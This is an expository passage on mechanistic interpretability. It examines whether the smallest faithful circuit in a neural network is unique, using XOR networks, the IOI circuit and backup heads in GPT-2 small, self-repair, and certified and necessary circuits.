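They also tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. A neuron's output is a number, so an interpretation needs a cut-off above which the output counts as 1. It also needs a gate, such as AND or OR, that gives the neuron's value from those of its input neurons. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

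Another network trained on XOR had 59 perfect circuits, one of which had 24 interpretations. These interpretations can differ on the intermediate steps. In some of them, a second-layer neuron receives a NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and a NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). With a cut-off of 0.777, the neuron computes the OR of those two values, but with a cut-off of 0.987, it is 1 only when the NAND is 1 and the NOR is 0, so it has already computed XOR.

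Other differences are slight. At the lower cut-off, another valid interpretation is that the neuron copies the NAND. The two descriptions differ only when the NAND is 0 and the NOR is 1, which no input can cause. The total of 45,543 therefore probably overstates how much the interpretations differ on real inputs.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, even though the count excluded the larger circuits. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s also had many alternatives, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

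Méloux and colleagues doubt that size can decide between competing explanations. They ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. This is clearly right about interpretations, since all 24 interpretations of one circuit have the same size. It is less clear for circuits, because the paper doesn't report the sizes of the 85 circuits or how many tie for smallest.

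### Ties for the smallest size

The network with 85 circuits has only 18 connections, so at least five of the circuits must have the same number of connections, though not necessarily the smallest number. The network with 59 circuits more strongly suggests a tie for smallest. Two of its first-layer neurons carry the OR of the inputs, and two of its second-layer neurons carry the XOR. If the smallest circuit needed one neuron from each pair, and either would work, four circuits would tie. But neurons that carry the same logical value can have different weights, so they may not be interchangeable.

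The evidence from language models points the other way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the smallest set of attention heads that could change the IOI answer was unique in all six models of GPT-2 size, at a threshold of 90 percent. (For GPT-2 small, this covers only sets drawn from the 14 heads that the researchers tested exhaustively.)

Differences between the tests may explain part of the contrast. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so many circuits can get a perfect score. A success rate measured on 2,048 pairs of prompts distinguishes sets of heads much more finely. If two of the smallest circuits both passed such a test, researchers could choose the one with the higher score, as long as the difference exceeded the sampling error.

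The sets of heads were also very small, with only two or three members. Larger circuits leave more room for alternatives.

### Many faithful circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small. They used learned masks and zero ablation, with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. For IOI, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, yet they had only 96 connections in common. On eight other benchmark datasets, pairs of accurate circuits shared between 5 and 11 percent of their combined connections.

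The two IOI circuits may be less independent than this suggests. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained, along with about 30,000 others. Accuracy fell to 46 percent, about the same as guessing. Either the second circuit needs some of the shared connections, or the other 30,000 interfere with it.

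Neither circuit is close to the smallest that can do most of the task. When the researchers searched 20 times, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, and those 11 alone gave the right answer on more than 90 percent of prompts. Three of them form a path from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output, and this path alone gave the right answer on 86.7 percent.

The path also seems important to the larger circuits. Removing its three connections reduced their average accuracy to 52.3 percent, and a new search that excluded all three found no circuit above 80 percent. The researchers found good circuits without the path only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

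These results show that a faithful and fairly small circuit need not be unique. They don't show that any circuits tie for smallest, and a preference for small circuits might well favour ones built around this path. But the search that found the path covered only subsets of the 11 shared connections. The full graph has nearly six trillion sets of three connections, so others may work too.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that we should expect alternative circuits. If each connection adds something to the score for an answer, different sets of connections can have nearly the same total. In a simplified example with 40 connections that each add between 0 and 1, there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of them, and every total lies between 0 and 20. If we divide that range into 2,000 intervals of 0.01, one of them must contain the totals of at least about 69 million circuits.

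This argument is much weaker for very small circuits. There are only 780 ways to choose two of the 40 connections, so with 200 intervals the argument guarantees only four circuits with nearly equal totals. It also doesn't guarantee that the crowded interval is near the full network's total. A network can therefore have many faithful circuits and still have a unique smallest one.

### Counting different units

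Whether a network has only one minimum circuit can depend on how researchers divide it into components. In the XOR example by Hadad and colleagues, {v1} is the only minimum circuit, and {v2, v4}, which also computes x2, is twice as large. If we merge v2 and v4 into one component, the network's output stays the same, but there are now two minimum circuits, each with one component.

We can also reverse the result by dividing v1. If v1 consisted of three neurons, all of them necessary, it would count as three, and {v2, v4} would be one of four circuits that tie at two. Neither change alters the computation. Hadad and colleagues let the user choose the level of detail, so their minimum is always specific to a particular graph.

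Published graphs of GPT-2 small differ in this way. An attention head has three inputs. Two determine which earlier positions it reads, and the third determines what it copies. Conmy and colleagues searched a graph of about 32,000 connections, with separate connections to each input of each head. Senthil Kumar gives all 12 heads in a layer one shared input, which reduces the total to 2,041. One connection to that input therefore corresponds to 36 in the finer graph, while a connection to an MLP counts as one in both.

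In the coarser graph, a circuit with two connections to attention layers is smaller than one with three connections to MLPs, but in the finer graph it is larger if each attention connection has to reach at least two heads. Neither count includes the computation inside a component, a limitation that Senthil Kumar acknowledges.

Some researchers instead build circuits from learned features, which are patterns of activity that may extend across many neurons. This avoids treating a whole layer as one component, but the number of features depends on the tool that extracts them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists as an open question whether feature circuits have as many alternatives as other circuits do.

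### Changing the test

The smallest circuit also depends on how researchers test faithfulness. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that seemingly minor choices in an ablation experiment could greatly change a circuit's score. Later work shows how much the circuits themselves change with these choices.

Raising the threshold from 90 to 95 percent changes the smallest set of heads in three of the six models in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, because each then needs one more head.

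Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with the same threshold and two kinds of ablation. The circuits averaged 353 connections when ACDC replaced activations with values from altered prompts and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which ablating the same neurons with zeros and with values from other inputs gave completely conflicting results.

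Chen and colleagues used another method for learning masks to compare a measure based only on the right answer with one based on the model's whole output distribution. For IOI, the circuits from different runs averaged 320 connections with the right-answer measure and 499 with the whole-distribution measure. The two least similar circuits shared 6 percent of their combined connections under the right-answer measure and 34 percent under the other. A stricter test can therefore reduce the number of competing circuits, but the circuits that pass it may be larger.

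Changing only the names in IOI prompts changed which connections EAP selected, although the names make no difference to the task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this more generally by creating 100 new datasets, each drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed, and searching for a circuit on each. On average across three models and three tasks, two circuits had in common 56 percent of the connections that appeared in either. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the figure was 80 percent.

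They also kept the data fixed and changed the attribution method's settings. The table shows the six resulting circuits for the year-comparison task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Each disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20 percent of inputs. The last column, derived from the overlaps they report, compares each circuit with the largest, which they use as the typical (median) circuit.

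| Scoring method | How scores are combined | Ablation | Connections | Shared with the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Sum | Average values | 28 | 28 |
| EAP | Sum | Altered prompt | 23 | 15 |
| EAP-IG, applied to internal activations | Sum | Altered prompt | 17 | 4 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Altered prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Gradients at the two endpoints only | Sum | Altered prompt | 16 | 13 |
| EAP-IG | Median | Altered prompt | 10 | 3 |

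The circuit with 10 connections is the smallest but also the least typical. It differs in one setting from the EAP-IG circuit with 16 connections, yet they share at most three connections. A researcher who strictly followed the rule of choosing the smallest circuit would select the one with 10 connections partly because of a decision to use medians instead of sums.

However, none of this proves that the true minimum is unstable, because these methods only estimate which connections matter. Méloux and colleagues note that more data won't help if several circuits meet the same criteria, but that some of the variation they measured may come from small samples and rough estimates. The circuits in the table also disagree with the model on about one input in five, and many researchers would reject all of them as unfaithful.

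Better estimates would not remove the dependence on the threshold, because the success rates in *Same behavior, different mechanism* are exact for its set of prompts. Researchers have to choose a threshold, and different reasonable choices give different smallest circuits.

### Reporting more than one circuit

One response is to report every circuit close to the smallest size. In the ten-neuron network from the section on hardness, the minimum circuit has eight neurons and five others have nine. Two of those five contain an idle neuron, so a researcher could leave them out and report four circuits. This avoids treating a difference of one neuron as decisive. But no efficient method can count or list such circuits in every network unless widely believed conjectures are false. In a large network, the list could also be too long for anyone to read.

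A less computationally demanding option is to repeat the search on resampled data and report how often each connection appears. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if pairs of the resulting circuits share at least 80 percent of their combined connections on average. Each resample requires a new search, and the search method may still never find some rival circuits.

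Researchers could instead report only the components that all the circuits share. For IOI, the 11 connections common to 20 circuits worked surprisingly well on their own, but shared components are not guaranteed to work. The four circuits in the ten-neuron network share three vertex neurons and the input and output neurons, but no edge neuron, so the shared part always outputs 0. The intersection can also shrink as researchers find more circuits. The 20 IOI circuits had 20 connections in common when the searches differed only in their random starting points, and 11 when Chen and colleagues also penalised overlap.

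The union keeps every alternative but has the opposite problem of being too large. For the four circuits, it is the entire ten-neuron network. For the 20 IOI circuits, it contains 7,382 connections, nearly eight times as many as the average circuit. The union may also be unfaithful. In the XOR network, {v1} and {v2, v4} each output x2, so the two values cancel when the circuits are combined, and the output is always 0. A monotone test would rule out this failure.

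### Adding criteria or accepting several explanations

Researchers could also still aim for one circuit but add further requirements, such as stability under small changes to the dataset, which *Certified Circuits* guarantees. Méloux and colleagues, in the XOR study, suggest drawing on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. This approach would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component.

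Requirements like these are better justified than an arbitrary choice between two small circuits. But each adds its own settings, and researchers must decide what to do when the criteria conflict. In the table above, the smallest circuit is not the most typical one, and the definition of faithfulness doesn't determine how many extra connections to accept for the sake of stability.

Researchers could also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different entities but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may not need a unique circuit. Descriptions at different levels of detail can also be compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation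 always depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so the same circuit can have more than one interpretation.

Accepting several circuits works best if they differ only in which parts they contain. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that structurally different circuits performed the same function in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analytic choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Someone who accepts several circuits therefore has to check whether they also agree on new inputs and under new interventions, which takes more experiments than choosing the smallest. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers a company that has to file a single explanation with a regulator. If the circuits disagree, the explanation it files could depend on which equally defensible choices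 its analyst made.

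## Whether the smallest circuit is the mechanism the network uses

A faithful circuit reproduces a behaviour after researchers ablate everything else, but the intact network may produce the behaviour differently. A search for small circuits discards any component that isn't needed to reproduce the behaviour. These can include backups that take over when other components fail, components that make the right answer less likely, and components that matter only on inputs the researchers didn't test.

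The smallest circuit can be far from the mechanism the network uses, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a network should output its input x, which is 0 or 1. A main route of two components in series passes x along. A single backup component also receives x, but copies it only when the main route's value is 0. The network outputs 1 if either the main route or the backup outputs 1.

| x | Main route | Backup | Output | Backup after we set the main route to 0 |
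|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the intact network, the backup always outputs 0 and the main route produces the whole output. Zero-ablating the main route activates the backup, which then gives the right output for both inputs. The backup alone is therefore faithful on every possible input. It has one component and the main route has two, so the backup is the smallest faithful circuit, even though it contributes nothing until we ablate the main route.

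### The published IOI circuit

Trained networks have backups too, and the best-known ones are in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit backwards from the output with path patching, which gives a head its value from another prompt but lets the change travel only along chosen paths. They sorted the 26 heads by what each appears to do when the prompt mentions Mary once and John twice:

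| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
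| Negative name movers | 2 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The researchers found the backups by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they ablated all three at once, and the score difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5 percent. Several other heads had changed their outputs. The negative name movers reduced the score difference less than before, and one began to increase it.

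The researchers then labelled eight heads as backups. These heads were outside the other groups, and their effects passed a threshold of 2 percent, which the researchers describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two copy both names equally, one favours the repeated name, and one writes against the repeated name. The researchers suspect the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

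If faithfulness were the only criterion, the whole network without its name movers would be a better circuit than the published one. It keeps about 95 percent of the score, while the published circuit keeps 87 percent.

Preferring smaller circuits as well as faithful ones doesn't help identify the mechanism the network uses. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that omits the two negative heads, which work against the answer in the intact model, and the eight backup heads, which can replace the name movers. It keeps only two heads each for induction and duplicate tokens. This circuit has 13 heads, half as many as the published one, and its score is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the published circuit's score differs by 0.46. Someone choosing by faithfulness and size would take the 13-head circuit despite the heads it omits.

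### Completeness and minimality

To rule out such circuits, Wang and colleagues added a criterion they call completeness. A circuit C is complete if, for every set K of its components, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small, where F is the average score difference and M is the full model. In other words, the circuit has to respond to damage as the network does. If K is the set of name movers, the network keeps working but the 13-head circuit has nothing left to copy the name, so the two scores are far apart.

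Their minimality criterion then keeps any component that matters once some set of others is removed, so it excludes idle components without excluding backups. A backup head can pass even if it makes little difference while the name movers are present, because it may matter when they are gone. All 26 heads passed, though removing the least important one changed the score by only about 1 percent of the full model's score.

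Testing every K was impractical, so the researchers tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets chosen by a greedy search to maximize the incompleteness score. The published circuit stayed close to the model on the random sets and the groups of heads, while the 13-head circuit did much worse. Both failed badly on the greedily chosen sets, where the published circuit's incompleteness reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score. Even the published circuit, the larger of the two, leaves out much of what the model can do when damaged. It also covers only attention heads, because the researchers left all the MLPs running. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

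Tests on unusual inputs gave mixed results. The published account implies that the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, so repeating both names should confuse it. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names were repeated, the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4 percent of prompts, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. The circuit had helped to predict a failure on prompts it wasn't built from. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior the researchers had not studied and could not fully explain. Drori's pronoun circuits are a clearer case of small circuits missing what the model does on other inputs, because they often failed completely when both people had the same gender.

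### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect after finding it in a much larger language model. It complicates circuit discovery because ablating an important component may have little effect, and a backup may look irrelevant until that component is removed.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that methods that examine components one at a time in the intact network cannot always solve the second problem. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect as a component that never does anything. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows.

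They tested this ranking on the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small. It placed a backup above another randomly chosen head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage as removing the name movers, did not reveal the backups.

The researchers then measured how differently a circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. This difference, the incompleteness score, was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.24 after they added the eight top-ranked heads. A simpler ranking, based on each head's effect after the name movers were removed, lowered the score to 0.18, but its heads matched the documented backups less well. A low incompleteness score therefore doesn't prove that a circuit contains the right parts. The method is also less convincing beyond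 IOI. Its ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups switch on at all. They took pairs of IOI prompts with the names exchanged and moved the outputs of two name movers gradually from their values on one prompt to their values on the other. Let λ be 1 when the name movers have their normal values, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when they have the other prompt's values. If a later head r were waiting for a failure, its contribution to the answer should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the researchers found that it usually followed a straight line,

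E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the name movers and γ_r is a fixed slope. Seven of the ten heads they could test fitted this rule, and all seven slopes were negative, so each head's contribution rose steadily as the name movers' signal weakened. On this view, the heads are counterweights that were already responding to the name movers before any ablation.

One negative name mover dominates the results with a slope of −0.89, while the slopes of the seven heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backups add up to only −0.32. In this experiment, much more of the apparent repair seems to come from one head suppressing the correct name less than from backups taking over. The evidence is thin, because it covers ten heads in one small model, and two of the seven heads no longer qualify as backups if the researchers refit the lines without the intact model.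 Their main experiments found similar counterweights in four larger models, but only on one true-or-false task and among components they had selected for writing words related to truth.

The measurements by Gong and colleagues fit a combination of the two views. When they removed all three name movers, the model's score difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, and the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. So the backups were already contributing before the removal, and they contributed more after it. When the researchers held the backups at their earlier values, the score difference dropped by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. That is still two-thirds of the original, so other changes must have helped keep it up.

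*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both processes in Pythia-410M, a model roughly three times the size of GPT-2 small. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copying almost stopped doing so. The backups did not respond in the same way when the researchers cut only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the backups, which suggests that much of the signal reaches the backups indirectly.

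How much an omission counts against the smallest circuit depends on what the omitted part does in the intact network. A fully dormant backup contributes nothing there, so a circuit that omits it can still describe normal operation correctly and will be wrong only about what happens after damage. A negative head is active on ordinary prompts, so omitting it removes part of the normal computation. Ahmad and colleagues cite a finding by Oskin that, across 18 models, the contributions opposing the predicted word were a median of seven times as large as those supporting it. Opposing parts therefore give more reason than backups to doubt that the smallest circuit is the mechanism, although backups have received more attention.

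### Tests against known mechanisms

Researchers can check a circuit against the network's true mechanism only if they already know that mechanism, for example because they compiled a short program into a transformer's weights with a tool such as Tracr. Both compiled circuits that Shi and colleagues examined passed their test for unnecessary connections, but researchers can learn little about self-repair from this, because a compiled network normally contains only what its program needs.

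InterpBench is a collection of test models that are trained rather than compiled. The training makes chosen components carry out a known program and stops the other components from affecting the output. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes a model of this type, with a planted IOI circuit. Such models look more like ordinary networks than compiled ones do, but the training removes alternatives to the planted circuit. A search method could therefore recover every true connection in them and still miss the backups in GPT-2 small.

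Conmy and colleagues built redundancy into their tiny transformer with an OR gate, and each of the three methods they tried missed at least one of the gate's inputs. This is only one very small network, but we would expect a search for sufficient circuits to miss such inputs.

Khadka compared circuits from the MechRL pruning policy with components that people had already found by hand. Those components were not planted in the network, and the human accounts of them may also have gaps.

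| Behaviour | Connections in the circuit | Known components recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 628 | 7 of 7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 11 of 12 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 7 of 8 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 5 of 5 |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 9 of 9 |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 3 of 3 |

The circuits recovered 42 of the 44 known components, but this count doesn't penalise superfluous parts. These circuits probably have many, since they are about 3 to 11 times as large as the ones ACDC found for the same behaviours. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs, so even a random circuit with hundreds of connections would include many of the known components. Khadka doesn't report how many such a random circuit would include.

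The other two checks test necessity and specificity. Removing a circuit from the full model reduced faithfulness to between −0.05 and 0.04, on the scale where total ablation scores 0. Random circuits of the same size also scored about 0, but they are easy to outperform because a random set of connections probably contains few useful paths from input to output.

The necessity result is more interesting because it means nothing outside the circuit could take over. But a circuit with hundreds of connections may already contain the backups. To test whether small circuits omit them, researchers would have to remove ACDC's much smaller circuits in the same way and see if the behaviour survived. Senthil Kumar's condensed IOI circuit suggests that some omissions are likely, since its 24 heads leave out three of the documented backups.

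### Certified circuits on shifted images

A small circuit that captures the mechanism should keep working when the inputs change. *Certified Circuits* tests this in image classifiers with up to 101 layers. For each of 100 kinds of object, the researchers selected the channels (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) that seemed most important for recognising it. They repeated the selection 1,000 times, randomly deleting about 60 percent of the example images each time, and kept only the channels that they could show were chosen more than 95 percent of the time. They then set all other channels to zero and measured how often the circuit recognised the object. The table gives the best results for one way of scoring channels.

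| Test images | Full network | Standard circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 81% | 86% | 96% |
| Objects in unusual settings (OOD-CV) | 20% | 74% | 93% |
| Naturally misleading photographs (ImageNet-A) | 9% | 62% | 94% |

The certified circuits also kept fewer channels on the two shifted sets, 34 percent compared with 40 percent for the standard circuits. When the researchers repeated the whole search on shifted images, the certified circuits usually changed less than the standard ones, except on a set of images of unfamiliar objects, where both kinds varied widely.

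The circuits carry over well as detectors of their own object, but they describe the network poorly. On the misleading photographs, the network is right 9 percent of the time and the certified circuit 94 percent, so the two must disagree on at least 85 percent. The circuits are therefore unfaithful under the definition used in most of the literature on language models. The accuracy figures also overstate how well the circuits detect objects, because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own object. A circuit that named that object for every image would score 100 percent.

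The gap between circuit and network shows that the discarded channels affected the prediction. In the intact network, they often pushed it towards a different object, which caused the network's mistakes. Leaving them out produces a better classifier but hides the cause of those mistakes.

At the settings the researchers used, the guarantee covers at most one change to the set of example images, and none if the theorem's strict inequality is taken literally. The improvement on shifted images is therefore an experimental result and doesn't follow from the proof. It seems to come from discarding unstable channels rather than from minimality, since the researchers never looked for the smallest circuit that would work.

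### Whether a stricter test brings the missing parts back

Defenders of minimality can reply that the faithfulness test is too weak. If a circuit had to match the network on more inputs, and for any values of the ablated components, the smallest circuit that passed might have to include the backups.

In the example at the start of this section, the backup alone is already faithful on both inputs, so testing more inputs cannot rule it out, but testing more replacement values can. Suppose each ablated component can take any value it has in the intact network on either input. If x is 0 and the main route takes its value from the other input, the output becomes 1, so the backup alone fails. The main route alone still passes, because the backup's value in the intact network is 0 on every input. The stricter test therefore identifies the route that the intact network uses, but it leaves out the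 backup.

The result changes if the second route always copies x, instead of only when the first route fails. The second route then has the value 1 whenever x is 1, and substituting that value when x is 0 gives the wrong output, so the smallest circuit that passes must include both routes. Similarly, a negative name mover's output depends on the names in the prompt, so replacing that output with values from other prompts should change the score. If the tolerance is tight enough, a circuit must include the negative name mover to pass.

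The reply therefore holds for parts that are active in the intact network, but not for dormant backups. A test can detect dormant backups only by damaging the circuit and the network together, as the completeness criterion does. Ahmad and colleagues would say that few backups are truly dormant. If so, a stricter test could recover most of them.

There is little experimental evidence either way. When Hadad and colleagues required circuits to work for a range of replacement values, the circuits barely changed in size. They averaged 65.6 of 72 filters for photographs, up from 65.1 under zero ablation, and 5.4 filters for the taxiing aircraft, down from 5.8. But the replacement values came from almost identical images, which expose little redundancy, and the researchers didn't check whether the circuits had gained backups. A more relevant experiment would run the 13-head IOI circuit with replacement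 values from many different prompts and see which heads had to be added back.

### Necessary circuits

Another reply is to look for what all the faithful circuits have in common. Adolfi and colleagues call this a necessary circuit, but they describe it in two ways that aren't equivalent. In one place they describe it as the neurons that all minimal circuits share. They formally define it as any set of neurons that includes at least one from every faithful circuit.

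The difference matters when a network has two separate routes, either of which is enough. The routes share no neurons apart from the input and output, so under the first description the necessary circuit is empty. Under the second, one neuron from each route will do, and ablating both neurons disables every faithful circuit. The formal definition is therefore the more useful one for a redundant network. (We have to set the input and output neurons aside, since every circuit contains them and either would qualify by itself.)

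When the faithfulness test is monotone, these sets are the same as the blocking sets of Hadad and colleagues, so the smallest blocking set is also the smallest necessary circuit.

A necessary circuit is good evidence about what the network can't do without, but it may describe very little of the mechanism. In the ten-neuron clique network, every faithful circuit contains vertex neuron a, so a alone is a necessary circuit. IOI seems to have a similar bottleneck. When Wang and colleagues gave the four S-inhibition heads outputs that pointed to the wrong name, the model's score difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. A small necessary circuit might consist of heads like these and not explain how the name movers, their backups and the negative heads produce the output.

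Finding a small necessary circuit is also NP-hard, whether the circuits have to match the network on one input or on all of them. Adolfi and colleagues rule out the same kinds of approximation as for the smallest faithful circuit. For researchers who mainly want to measure redundancy, they suggest the more manageable problem of checking whether the network can lose any k components from a set H without changing its output. This takes at most 2^|H| tests on a given input. For the three name movers and eight backups, that is 2,048 tests, which is practical for a model the size of GPT-2 small.

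### What suffices and what happens

The last reply is to accept most of the objection. Adolfi and colleagues say that a sufficient circuit describes which neurons can produce a behaviour in isolation, and that the minimum one is the shortest such description. They treat finding the neurons whose removal would break the full network as a separate problem, which they call circuit ablation. On this reading, a smallest faithful circuit is not meant to describe everything that happens in the intact network.

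The evidence supports this reply better than the other two. Stricter tests can recover some of the missing parts, but nobody has shown that they recover the backups in a language model. Looking for necessary circuits addresses a different question, and those circuits can be as incomplete as the smallest one. By contrast, nearly every experiment above shows a difference between what is sufficient and what the network does, including the experiments on image classifiers, where the circuits correctly classify photographs that the network gets wrong.

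Accepting the reply means giving up an explanation of the original network, which many researchers want. The reply also needs a qualification, because a circuit is sufficient only under a particular ablation. In the constructed example, the backup can produce the output by itself only because zeroing the main route switches it on.

Whether the smallest faithful circuit is enough depends on what it is used for. The 13-head IOI circuit shows that a small part of GPT-2 small can do the task almost exactly as well as the whole model. But someone who relied on the circuit to disable the behaviour by removing the three heads that copy the name would leave the model with about 95 percent of its score.
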